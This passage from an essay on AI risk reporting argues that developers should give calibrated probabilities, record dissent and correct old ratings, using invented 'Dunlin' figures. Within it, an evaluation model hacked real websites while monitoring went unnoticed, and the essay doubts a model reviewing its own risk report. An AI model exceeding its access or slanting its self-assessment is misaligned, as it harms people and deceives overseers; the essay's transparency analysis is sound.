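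Neither California nor New York has a strong way to check what a developer writes. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California's law lacks verification. New York's legislators dropped third-party audits from the final Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Officials in both states will depend heavily on what the developer tells them, including what it says about its own doubts.

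Congress may add to these duties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major federal proposals, none of which is law. Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

### How liability affects the wording

A ban on misleading statements could make companies less candid. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the law's ban gives AI companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. California requires some disclosure, so large developers can't stay entirely silent, but they can still choose words that are hard to prove wrong.

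A cautious lawyer can easily keep a report from being proved wrong by making its claims vague or by hedging all of them. "The risk is low" could hardly turn out to be false when nobody has defined "low". If a report says of every threshold that the developer "cannot rule out" a crossing, no later discovery will contradict it, but readers can't tell which thresholds the developer is worried about.

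Saying only "low risk" or "cannot rule out" protects a company less than it seems to. If the public report on Dunlin said only that the risk was low, and an investigator then found an email with one assessor's estimate of 30 percent, the company would have to explain why it had left that estimate out. An unexplained "cannot rule out" can also mislead if the developer thinks that crossing the threshold is likely.

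A stated probability is hard to prove false. If the developer says there is a 15 percent chance that Dunlin crosses the threshold, and it later turns out to cross, that doesn't make the statement a lie, because about one in seven such verdicts should end that way. An investigator can check whether 15 percent was the developer's real estimate and whether the evidence made it reasonable, which are the two parts of California's exemption. A record of five separate answers, with reasons and dates, is good evidence on both.

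The more serious objection to numbers is that they could be used against the company in court after a disaster. A victim's lawyer could tell a jury that the company knew there was a 15 percent chance and released the model anyway, whereas a rating of "low" would be much weaker evidence. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, a $1 million penalty is small compared with what such a case might cost, so its lawyers will probably worry more about the jury than about the attorney general.

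Leaving the number out of the public report would only partly solve that problem, since the assessors' estimates would still exist and a court could probably obtain them. The company could avoid writing any estimates down, but then its board would have to make decisions without them. The company is better protected if it reports the number together with what it did in response. A developer that wrote "15 percent, so we applied the stronger safeguards" has shown that it took the risk seriously.

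Regulators could make it easier for developers to be candid. If the AI Office or a state asked every developer for a percentage range, no company would stand out for giving one. Confidential channels also help. California exempts the summaries of internal-use risks from its public records law, and the AI Office receives reports that the public never sees in full. But a developer should use the same figures in private and in public. If it tells the state 15 percent and the public "negligible", the discrepancy could be used as evidence against it.

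The ban also covers exaggeration, since the text isn't limited to statements that understate a model's capabilities. A company that overstated what its model can do to impress investors could be in breach.

### A one-page brief for the board

Directors have less time than regulators and a harder task, because they have to make a decision. The European Code presumes that a company has divided responsibility properly if, among other things, a board committee or independent body oversees the risk and the executive who monitors it does not also run research or product development. That executive is the obvious person to sign the brief, because someone whose launch depends on the verdict has a reason to slant it.

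In Anthropic's words, its Responsible Scaling Officer makes "the ultimate determination" of how a new model affects the company's latest risk report. Outside evaluators' views also inform the decision.

OpenAI described a staged process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It has introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe, and it requires one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. A verdict that is good enough for one step may not be good enough for the next. A 15 percent chance that the model has crossed a threshold might be tolerable while 50 researchers use it on a closed network, but too high when anyone can buy access. Reviewers therefore need a new brief at each stage, with updated figures for the consequences of a wrong verdict. Since a safety case is written to support a conclusion, the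 brief should also give the best evidence against that conclusion.

Here is a brief on Dunlin, again with invented figures.

| Item | Brief to the board, 1 December |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Whether to release Dunlin this month, and with which safeguards |
| Verdict | Dunlin does not cross our threshold for novel weapons |
| Likelihood that it does | 15 percent; the five assessors ranged from 5 to 30 percent |
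| Confidence | Low. We ran one kind of test, with no laboratory work and no human comparison |
| Cost if we assume it falls short and it crosses | $2 billion in expected damage with ordinary safeguards |
| Cost if we assume it crosses and it falls short | $60 million in lost sales, because stronger filters also block legitimate research |
| Option A | Release with ordinary safeguards |
| Option B | Release with stronger safeguards, which cost $60 million and would prevent 90 percent of the damage |
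| Option C | Wait three months and build safeguards that would prevent all of it, at a total cost of $150 million |
| Recommendation | Option B |
| What more testing could change | Results from 60 new projects are due by 31 January. Three successes would reopen the choice between B and C. A clean result could justify A, but only if human specialists usually succeed at the projects |

A second small table would show the directors how much the recommendation depends on the likelihood. It would list the expected cost of each option, including expected damage.

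| Chance that Dunlin crosses | A: ordinary safeguards | B: stronger safeguards | C: wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 million | $70 million | $150 million |
| 15% | $300 million | $90 million | $150 million |
| 30% | $600 million | $120 million | $150 million |

Option B is cheapest in every row, and it remains cheapest whenever the chance of a crossing is between about 3 and 45 percent. The board can therefore choose it without deciding which assessor is right.

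The damage estimate can change the decision. If a crossing would cause an expected $20 billion of damage instead of $2 billion, option B would cost $360 million at a 15 percent chance and $160 million at 5 percent. Waiting (option C) would be cheaper in both cases. At 15 percent, it becomes cheaper than B once the expected damage exceeds $6 billion. Nobody can estimate the cost of a novel epidemic to within a factor of ten, so the directors should spend more of the meeting on the damage estimate than on the likelihood. They may also be willing to pay more to avoid a catastrophe than a simple average suggests, which would be another reason to wait.

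A brief that gave only the verdict and its likelihood would have left all this out. It would also have encouraged the directors to ask for more tests, even though the most uncertain number on the page is not about the model.

### Where summaries and reports disagree

Most outsiders will read only the summary of a report, which can leave out hedges that appear in the full text. Anthropic's recent system cards contain several examples. These cards are unusually detailed, and readers can compare the hedged and unhedged wording only because the company published both.

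| Subject | Summary | Body of the card | Effect on someone who reads only the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, risk from misalignment | "low", until a correction | "very low" | Too alarmed |
| Mythos 5.1, known weapons | The model "has CB-1 capabilities" | "difficult to say with full confidence" | Too alarmed |
| Mythos 5.1, automated research | Risk is low | Risk is low, with less confidence than in earlier reports | Too reassured |
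| Mythos 5.1, METR's testing | Findings "consistent with this assessment" | METR did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold | Too reassured |

The first was a mistake. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 card on 9 June 2026 and corrected the summary on 25 June, with a note at the front explaining the change. Until then, the summary and the body gave different ratings for the same risk. When Anthropic actually raised that rating to "low" in August, anyone who had read only the uncorrected summary would not have seen the level it rose from.

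The CB-1 sentence changed the threshold as well as the degree of certainty. In the summary, Anthropic says that the model could "meaningfully help" someone with basic training to synthesise a known weapon. This wording replaces the definition's "significantly" with a vaguer term, covers only making the weapon rather than obtaining and deploying it, and drops the reference to catastrophe. Three months earlier, in the summary of the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic had correctly written that it would "treat the model as having" these capabilities, and it could have reused that wording.

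The omission about automated research matters more because it makes the news sound better. The summary says the model's effect on the pace of research is in line with current trends. The body adds that Anthropic has seen early signs of a possible acceleration, and that its indicators lag, so it would have trouble detecting a very recent change.

The problem with how the summary reports METR's findings is subtler. "Consistent with" is true of any evidence that doesn't contradict a claim, including weak evidence. METR's overall conclusion did support Anthropic's verdict. But in a METR test where models compete to speed up the training of a small language model, Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Anthropic's public models. METR called this consistent with "an above-trend increase" in some skills that matter for AI research. It thought the model's training might have targeted similar tasks,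 so the result may mean little. Even so, the result fits poorly with a summary that mentions only current trends. An equally short summary could have said "METR thinks full automation is unlikely but did not check our threshold."

A summary is sometimes more hedged than the body of the report. The Mythos 5.1 summary says that Anthropic holds its CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty", while the body says only, in its main verdict, that Anthropic has "determined" that the model does not cross the threshold. This inconsistency looks like the result of different people writing different passages, or one person paraphrasing imprecisely, rather than a deliberate effort to reassure readers.

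When ratings in the summary differ from those in the body, paraphrase is the likely cause and the easiest to prevent. Whoever writes the summary should copy each verdict from the body word for word, with its likelihood and confidence. Someone else should then compare every rating in the two documents. For a card with half a dozen verdicts, this would take less than an hour.

Some readers need a simpler version, and *Rewriting Threshold Classification under Uncertainty* (Samadi, 2026) shows one way to write it. Samadi took a passage from Anthropic's February risk report about which models receive stronger safeguards and rewrote it for policy readers, the public and the company's own staff. The original states the rule first and the uncertainty later. Samadi put the two closer together, so someone who quotes the rule is more likely to include the uncertainty. His version for the public also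 says directly that the tests "do not measure real-world danger". He did not try the rewrites on readers, and none of the three versions states how large the uncertainty is, because Anthropic had not given a number.

### One rating in the news

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain that the risk was very low.

The Axios story on the August report says that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk, "citing recent cybersecurity incidents", but leaves out the uncertainty. The headline says that the company "sees AI risks rising". In three steps, "we are less sure that the risk is very low" had become "the risk is going up".

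Little of this is the reporter's fault. Anthropic had changed a word that describes risk, and a reader is entitled to take the change at face value. The reporter also wrote near the top of the story that the most serious risks are still low. To show that only its confidence has changed, a company should keep the rating and lower the stated confidence, as Anthropic did for automated research.

That approach has its own problem, because the lowered confidence for automated research was also reported badly. Axios quoted Anthropic's statement that it was "less confident" than before, but placed it late in the story and presented it as a remark about Model 2, an unreleased system. In the Mythos 5.1 card, the reduced confidence applies to Anthropic's risk rating for automated research. Anthropic calls that risk "Autonomy threat model 2", which is easy to confuse with the system called Model 2.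 Such labels are harmless inside a company, but it should not use them in documents for outside readers.

Axios kept one hedge intact in the same story, reporting that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". The doubt was the news, so no reporter could leave it out. This is only one article, but it suggests that a statement to the press should build the uncertainty into the sentence that makes the claim, so that cutting it would leave nothing to report.

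For the August rating, Anthropic could have said: "We are less sure than before that the risk is very low, so we now call it low." For Dunlin, the developer might write: "We think Dunlin probably could not replace a weapons specialist, but there is about a 15 percent chance that it could, so we are releasing it with our strongest safeguards." An editor could still cut the second half of either sentence, but a reporter on deadline will usually use a finished sentence rather than write a new one. The experiments on official statistics also suggest that giving an honest figure reduces trust only slightly.

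### What a developer can withhold

Every public version of a verdict leaves something out, sometimes for good reason. A list of the projects that Dunlin nearly solved, for example, would be useful to a weapons team. SB 53 lets developers make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as they can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full text for five years. Under the European Code, developers publish a summary at most, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risk, while the AI Office sees everything except what national security law forbids.

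A redaction becomes a problem when the stated confidence depends on the missing text. Part of Anthropic's verdict on automated research is that AI has not doubled the company's pace of progress. The public evidence for this is an index of benchmark scores, on which Mythos 5.1 scores 162 (range 158 to 169), roughly on the trend of the models just before it. The other evidence is a set of internal measures of research speed. Anthropic says these show no sustained doubling caused by AI, but that many are sensitive, so it has removed them from the public risk report. Outsiders know what the company concluded from the measures, but not how many there are, how close any came to a doubling or whether they agree.

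The company could have said more without giving away its secrets. To use invented figures, it could have written, "We track nine measures. Seven suggest that AI has sped up our research by less than 50%, two suggest a speedup of 50% to 100%, and none suggests more. The slowest measure to update is three months out of date." This would reveal a little about the company's pace to competitors, but it would also show readers that the verdict was clear on seven measures and possibly close on the other two.

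Similar substitutes exist for most of what a developer would want to hide.

| Withheld | What can stay public |
|---|---|
| The test projects | How many there were, how the testers chose them, the pass mark and how human specialists did |
| The prompts that worked best | How long the testers spent on prompting and how much the scores rose |
| Internal measures of research speed | How many there are, which way each points and how old the data are |
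| A confidential source | What kind of claim it supports and how far it moved the estimate |

The last row applies to METR's undisclosed source on Mythos 5.1. If METR had said whether it would have reached the same conclusion without the source, readers could have judged how much they were taking on trust.

A developer can test its redactions by giving the public version to a colleague who has not seen the full one and asking what confidence the evidence supports. If the developer says "high" and the colleague says "low", the developer can release more of the text or ask an outside body that has seen all of it to state publicly whether it agrees. If it can do neither, it should give both levels: "We have high confidence in this verdict, but the published evidence alone supports only low confidence." Few developers will want to publish that statement, but a regulator can tell from it that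 the redacted pages are the ones to request.

Developers should never redact the verdict, its likelihood, the confidence level, the number of trials or whether there was any disagreement. None of these would help an attacker build anything, and it is hard to see how they could be trade secrets. Redacting them protects only the developer's reputation, which is not one of the grounds for redaction that California allows.

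## Revising a verdict and recording disagreement

Developers release new models every month or two, run better tests and rewrite their thresholds, so few verdicts last long. Readers of the old verdict need to know why the new one is different. US Directive 203 requires analysts to say whether a major judgement agrees with what they published earlier, departs from it or covers a subject for the first time, and to make clear how new information or different reasoning led to it. The explanation can be short, but the directive tells analysts to avoid boilerplate, so "in light of recent developments" would not be enough.

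A verdict on a capability threshold can change for four main reasons.

| What changed | Example | What it means for the old verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Anthropic replaces Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 | It still holds for the old model |
| The evidence | A new trial shows that the testers had used poor prompts | It may have been wrong all along |
| The threshold | Anthropic rewrites the definition of CB-2 | It answered a different question |
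| The authors' confidence | A developer stops trusting one of its arguments | It may be right, but it deserves less trust |

A residual risk rating can also change because the safeguards have improved or failed. If two causes act at once, the developer should try to separate them. Suppose a new model scores 10 points higher than the last one, but the testers also used better prompts. If the old model gains 6 points from the same prompts, only about 4 of the 10 points come from the new model.

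### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's change of its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026 belongs in the last row of the table. Incidents in cybersecurity tests had made Anthropic less certain, although The Next Web quotes the company as writing that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, describes an evaluation in which a model had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old tests. Part of its case for low risk is that a model trying to cause a catastrophe would have to misbehave many times, and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt. Anthropic's long failure to notice real hacking weakens the claim about monitoring. It could have told readers more by naming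 that claim and saying how much less it now relied on it.

Anthropic had also kept the same label when its estimate of the risk rose. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's models that summer as very low but not fully negligible. In April 2026 Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but judged the risk to be higher than for earlier models and still labeled it "very low". When Anthropic later changed the label, it thought its arguments still supported the old one.

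The dates are also confusing. The August report describes the company as of 15 July and rates the risk as low. The Claude Opus 5 system card, dated 24 July, cites Anthropic's assessment that Fable 5 posed very low risk. A reader who sorts the two documents by the dates they describe would conclude that the risk fell in July. Each rating needs two dates, one for the situation it describes and one for the newest information behind it.

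### What the word "low" leaves out

To use a rating of "low", readers need to know the event, the period and the probability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) roughly defines the event, using "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. Anthropic has not attached a probability to the rating. A 1 percent chance of rain is low, but almost no one would accept a 1 percent chance each year of global collapse.

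Raising a risk rating because of doubt is reasonable in itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.01 percent if its safety argument is sound and 1 percent if it isn't. If the developer is 95 percent sure of the argument, the overall chance is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.06 percent. If worrying incidents then lower its confidence to 80 percent, the overall chance becomes 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 1 ≈ 0.21 percent. That is about 3.5 times as high as before, although the estimate for a sound argument is still 0.01 percent. Thezvi agreed with Anthropic's new rating for this kind of reason, and would have called the risk low even after accepting the company's central claims.

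A board can't learn how to reduce the risk from the word "low" alone. Another developer might also face a 0.21 percent chance because it has a sound argument but unreliable filters, and both developers would report "low". The second developer should fix its filters, while the first should find out whether its argument holds, perhaps by paying outsiders to look for flaws in it.

Verbal risk ratings also can't be added up. Anthropic divided the total risk into parts and rated them separately. It rated the risk that someone deliberately engineers a misaligned model as low, so, as thezvi points out, the total could not be less than low. Numbers would have made the inconsistency obvious, since a total of 0.05 percent can't include a part of 0.1 percent.

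A developer that wants to keep verbal labels can define them, for instance "very low" as a yearly chance below 0.1 percent and "low" as 0.1 to 1 percent. It can then state its estimate and its confidence in the underlying argument separately: "We estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.2 percent. If our main argument is sound, the chance is 0.01 percent, and we are about 80 percent sure that it is sound."

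### Correcting an old rating

The August report also revised an earlier rating. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as very low. It now says that the risk its models posed in February was low rather than very low, according to The Next Web. The February report did not take into account the platforms on which about 50,000 people gave feedback on Anthropic's models. Filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off on those platforms from May 2025 until April 2026, and the setting that turned them off also turned off logging.

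Anthropic used a model to search the affected conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the 62 from neither source, plus 30 from red teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, but it doesn't justify the February rating, because the risk existed even if no one exploited it.

A correction of this kind does not show whether the risk has since gone up. Readers who compare the published ratings, "very low" in February and "low" later in the year, will assume that the risk rose, though Anthropic now thinks it was already low in February. A developer can prevent this misreading by listing each old rating as published alongside the rating it would now give for the same date.

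Anthropic's system cards are harder to follow on this point. Anthropic called the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" in May, in the card for Claude Opus 4.8. In September it called the risk "low, but still not negligible", in a passage that doesn't mention the earlier, lower rating. The missing filters can't fully explain the difference, because they had been running since April. One likely reason is that finding the gap made Anthropic think other gaps were more probable, as it wrote in August. Readers of the card have to look for that reason in a different document.

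Anthropic's policy doesn't require such corrections. Each risk report must review changes in safeguards since the last report, certain decisions to use models internally, and any missed safety goals, but not whether earlier ratings were right. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting the February rating anyway, and should add a review of earlier ratings to the policy's requirements.

### A new definition of CB-2

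On 26 May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons. The old wording appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

| | Old definition | New definition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | "significantly help" threat actors | "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise | Harder to cross |
| Users | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | For example, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, but no leading specialist | Unclear |
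| Harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier to cross |
| Compared with | Not stated | For example, a world with only the AI models of 2023 | The bar does not rise as AI spreads |

In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic called its change to the threshold "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". It believed its past arguments that models fell short would hold under either definition. But in its log of policy changes, Anthropic wrote that the update "revises" the threshold. Thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, also calls it a revision, and describes the new threshold as "strictly harder" to pass because other kinds of help no longer count.

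"Strictly harder" goes too far, since the new definition covers less destructive weapons than the old one. But the criticism is right about the kind of help. A model that greatly speeds up a team that already has its specialist might have crossed the old threshold, but it would not cross the new one. This case is realistic, because Anthropic says in the same card that it is uncertain how much Opus 4.8 could speed up people with existing expertise.

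Anthropic's best defence is that it had already interpreted the old definition narrowly when it assessed Mythos Preview in April, and had published an explanation of that reading. Even so, an outsider who applied the old definition as written could easily have reached a different verdict. The Next Web reports that, according to the August report, Anthropic's models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. That description of uplift is very close to the old definition.

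The change looked worse because two weeks later Anthropic published its verdict on Mythos 5, which it placed near the border of CB-2. Readers can't rule out that the company changed the rule to suit the model, though the timing doesn't show that it did. Thezvi argues that companies should need much stronger reasons for relaxing a rule, especially while a decision under it is pending.

A developer can also keep relying on a verdict after the threshold's definition has changed. Anthropic ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risks on Opus 4.8, reasoning that the stronger Mythos Preview had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. It had reached that verdict on Mythos Preview under the threshold's old wording.

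When a statistics office changes how it measures unemployment, it often publishes both the old and new figures for a while. Developers should do the same when they redefine a threshold. Anthropic could have written that Mythos 5 fell short of the new CB-2 definition, then given its verdict under the old definition, read both literally and as intended. A paragraph would have been enough to show whether the change affected the verdict.

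Anthropic explained its July change to the automated-research threshold better, in enough detail that someone who disagrees knows exactly what to object to. The changelog describes a case that had come up in discussion, in which AI progress is steady or slowing overall but would be dramatically slower without AI's help. Anthropic says this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue rather than accelerate.

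### Putting dissent in print

People inside the company have usually argued about a verdict before it changes. The public learned of one such argument in August from a review of the risk report, which Anthropic had asked a Claude model to carry out. According to the review, the decision to raise the misalignment rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Readers can infer that the evidence would have supported either rating, but they don't know how many people favoured each one or why.

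Anthropic's policy requires its executives to share internal feedback on a risk report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but not to publish it.

Recording dissent takes little extra work if the developer starts early. Each assessor writes down an estimate and a reason before the group meets, as the five did for Dunlin, and again afterwards. The developer keeps both sets, because an assessor who changed their mind may have been persuaded by a good argument or may have deferred to a senior colleague. Anyone who still disagrees writes their own paragraph, since the majority may not explain the opposing view well. The public report can leave out names, although colleagues in a team of five will probably guess who disagreed.

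Printing every disagreement would make the verdict hard to find. The difference between estimates of 10 and 15 percent seldom matters, but the summary should include a dissent if the board would decide differently based on the dissenter's estimate.

Here is how Dunlin's developer might report the results that were due on 31 January, again with invented figures:

> We still judge that Dunlin does not cross our threshold for novel weapons. We now put the chance that it does at 5 percent (range 2 to 20 percent), down from 15 percent (range 5 to 30 percent) on 1 December. The model and the threshold are the same, but we have new evidence. Our estimate fell because human specialists succeeded at 24 of the 60 new projects, which suggests that the projects are a fair test. It would have fallen slightly further, but Dunlin succeeded at 2 of them after two more weeks of work on prompting. Three successes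 would have made us withdraw the verdict. Our confidence has risen from low to medium. One of our five assessors disagrees, puts the chance at 20 percent, and writes: "Two weeks of prompting took Dunlin from no successes to two. An attacker would have months."

The dissenter may be giving too much weight to two successes. A model with a steady success rate of 2 percent has a 30 percent chance of failing 60 projects in a row and a 34 percent chance of succeeding at two or more of the next 60, so luck could explain both results. But the developer published the dissenter's argument, so readers can judge it themselves.

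### Who reviews the verdict

Reviewers differ mainly in how much they can see and how free they are to criticise. Four reviews of Anthropic's work show the range.

| Review | What the reviewers saw | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team, on the 2025 pilot report | The full text, including redacted parts | Employees |
| METR, on the 2025 pilot report | The full text, including redacted parts | A separate organisation |
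| Claude Mythos 5, on the August 2026 report | The draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code | None: Anthropic made the model, and the report assesses it |
| MCNAIR, on the CB-2 verdict for Mythos 5.1 | Public documents | A separate organisation |

For the pilot report, Anthropic (2025) asked both groups whether its redactions were appropriate, then edited the text in response to their reviews. This corrects mistakes before the public sees them, but readers may not be able to tell which criticisms the final text already answers. METR dealt with this problem by publishing two versions of its review of the February 2026 report, one for the original text and one that anticipated the revisions.

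The Claude model took 24 minutes to write its review, which The Next Web describes. The review began by declaring a conflict of interest and called the section it examined candid and largely faithful, but it made three criticisms. First, one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Second, a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Third, Anthropic had redacted an entire informative incident when it could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two deserved more detail, but published the report without adding it.

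The model's criticisms are useful because they are specific and people with access can check them. Its praise is much weaker evidence. The report was about whether models like this one are misaligned, and a misaligned model would have a strong reason to approve of a reassuring draft. Even an aligned model may miss the same problems its developers miss.

MCNAIR had the least access but found a possible flaw in the test with unpublished RNA data. People had up to three hours, while Mythos 5.1 had two hours of computing and a budget of one million tokens, the units of text a model processes. MCNAIR priced that budget at about $50 and estimated that the human participants had received 2 to 10 times more resources. If so, Anthropic may have underestimated the model. MCNAIR agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2, but called it highly concerning that Anthropic had not asked outsiders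 to check the verdict. Outsiders working from public documents can suggest a test with a bigger budget, but they can't run it on a version of the model without safeguards.

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the automated-research threshold. So if Anthropic decides that no model crosses the threshold, the policy doesn't require anyone else to check that decision. The trust can still request a review, but thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August report.

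The rule is a good one when it applies. Reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial stake in Anthropic, they see nearly everything, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Applying the rule to a whole risk report would be a lot of work, since the August report was 186 pages long. Anthropic could begin with the verdict closest to its threshold, which is probably CB-2 now.

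### Scoring the percentages

A developer that often gives models a 15 percent chance of crossing a threshold should want to know whether about 15 percent of those models do cross it. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Friedman and colleagues used it to compare numbers with words. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. Here is how it would work for four invented forecasts.

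| Forecast | Stated chance | Did it happen? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside tester will get a higher score from the model than we did | 80% | Yes | 0.2² = 0.04 |
| An expert red teamer will give our next model the top rating | 20% | No | 0.2² = 0.04 |
| Someone will find a reliable way around our filters within six months | 30% | Yes | 0.7² = 0.49 |
| Our next model will score higher than this one on our virology tasks | 90% | Yes | 0.1² = 0.01 |

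The average is 0.145, and most of it comes from the third forecast. The developer was too optimistic about its filters, which is useful to know when it next claims that residual risk is low.

Intelligence analysts have shown that an office can score its forecasts. Mandel and Barnes, in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were very good at telling what would happen from what would not, but they were underconfident, expressing more doubt than their record justified. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy. If AI assessors are similar, they will hedge most on the verdicts that boards care about most. They could instead be overconfident, since some of the volunteers that Friedman and colleagues studied were overconfident at the extremes. A developer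 can correct for either bias only if it scores its assessors' verdicts.

Threshold verdicts themselves are very hard to score, because if the safeguards work, a model that crosses the threshold may never reveal it.

This can mislead a developer that checks its estimates against only the crossings it knows about. Suppose it gives each of 20 models a 15 percent chance of crossing a threshold, and three do. If it learns of only one, it will record a crossing rate of 5 percent. It will then conclude that its estimates were too high and start lowering them, even though they matched the actual rate.

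Having few verdicts also makes it hard to check the stated probabilities. The chance that none of ten models crosses a threshold is about 20 percent if each has a 15 percent chance of crossing, and about 60 percent if each has a 5 percent chance. Even ten verdicts with known answers would therefore be only weak evidence about which figure was right. If the developer rewrites the threshold in the meantime, nobody may be able to tell which definition an old forecast used.

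Developers should therefore also publish forecasts that somebody can check within months. The rice exercise would have been a good subject. In June 2026 most of the non-specialist teams using Mythos 5 beat the specialists, and in September, with Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better. If Anthropic had published beforehand the chance it gave each result, readers would now know a little more about its judgement.

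Developers can also check their calibration by forecasting test scores. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3, according to thezvi, while the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8. Before testing its next model, Anthropic could publish a range that it is 80 percent sure will contain the score. Over a few years, about four in five such ranges should contain the actual score. Forecasting test scores well doesn't prove that a team can judge a threshold, but a team that keeps getting the scores wrong should also widen its ranges on the thresholds.

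Developers can also retest old models. A year after a verdict, they could take the same model with its safeguards off, apply the best prompts and tools found since, and ask a new group of assessors whether it crosses the threshold as originally defined. Dunlin's developer could state in advance the probability that the new group will overturn the verdict, then score that forecast when the group reports.
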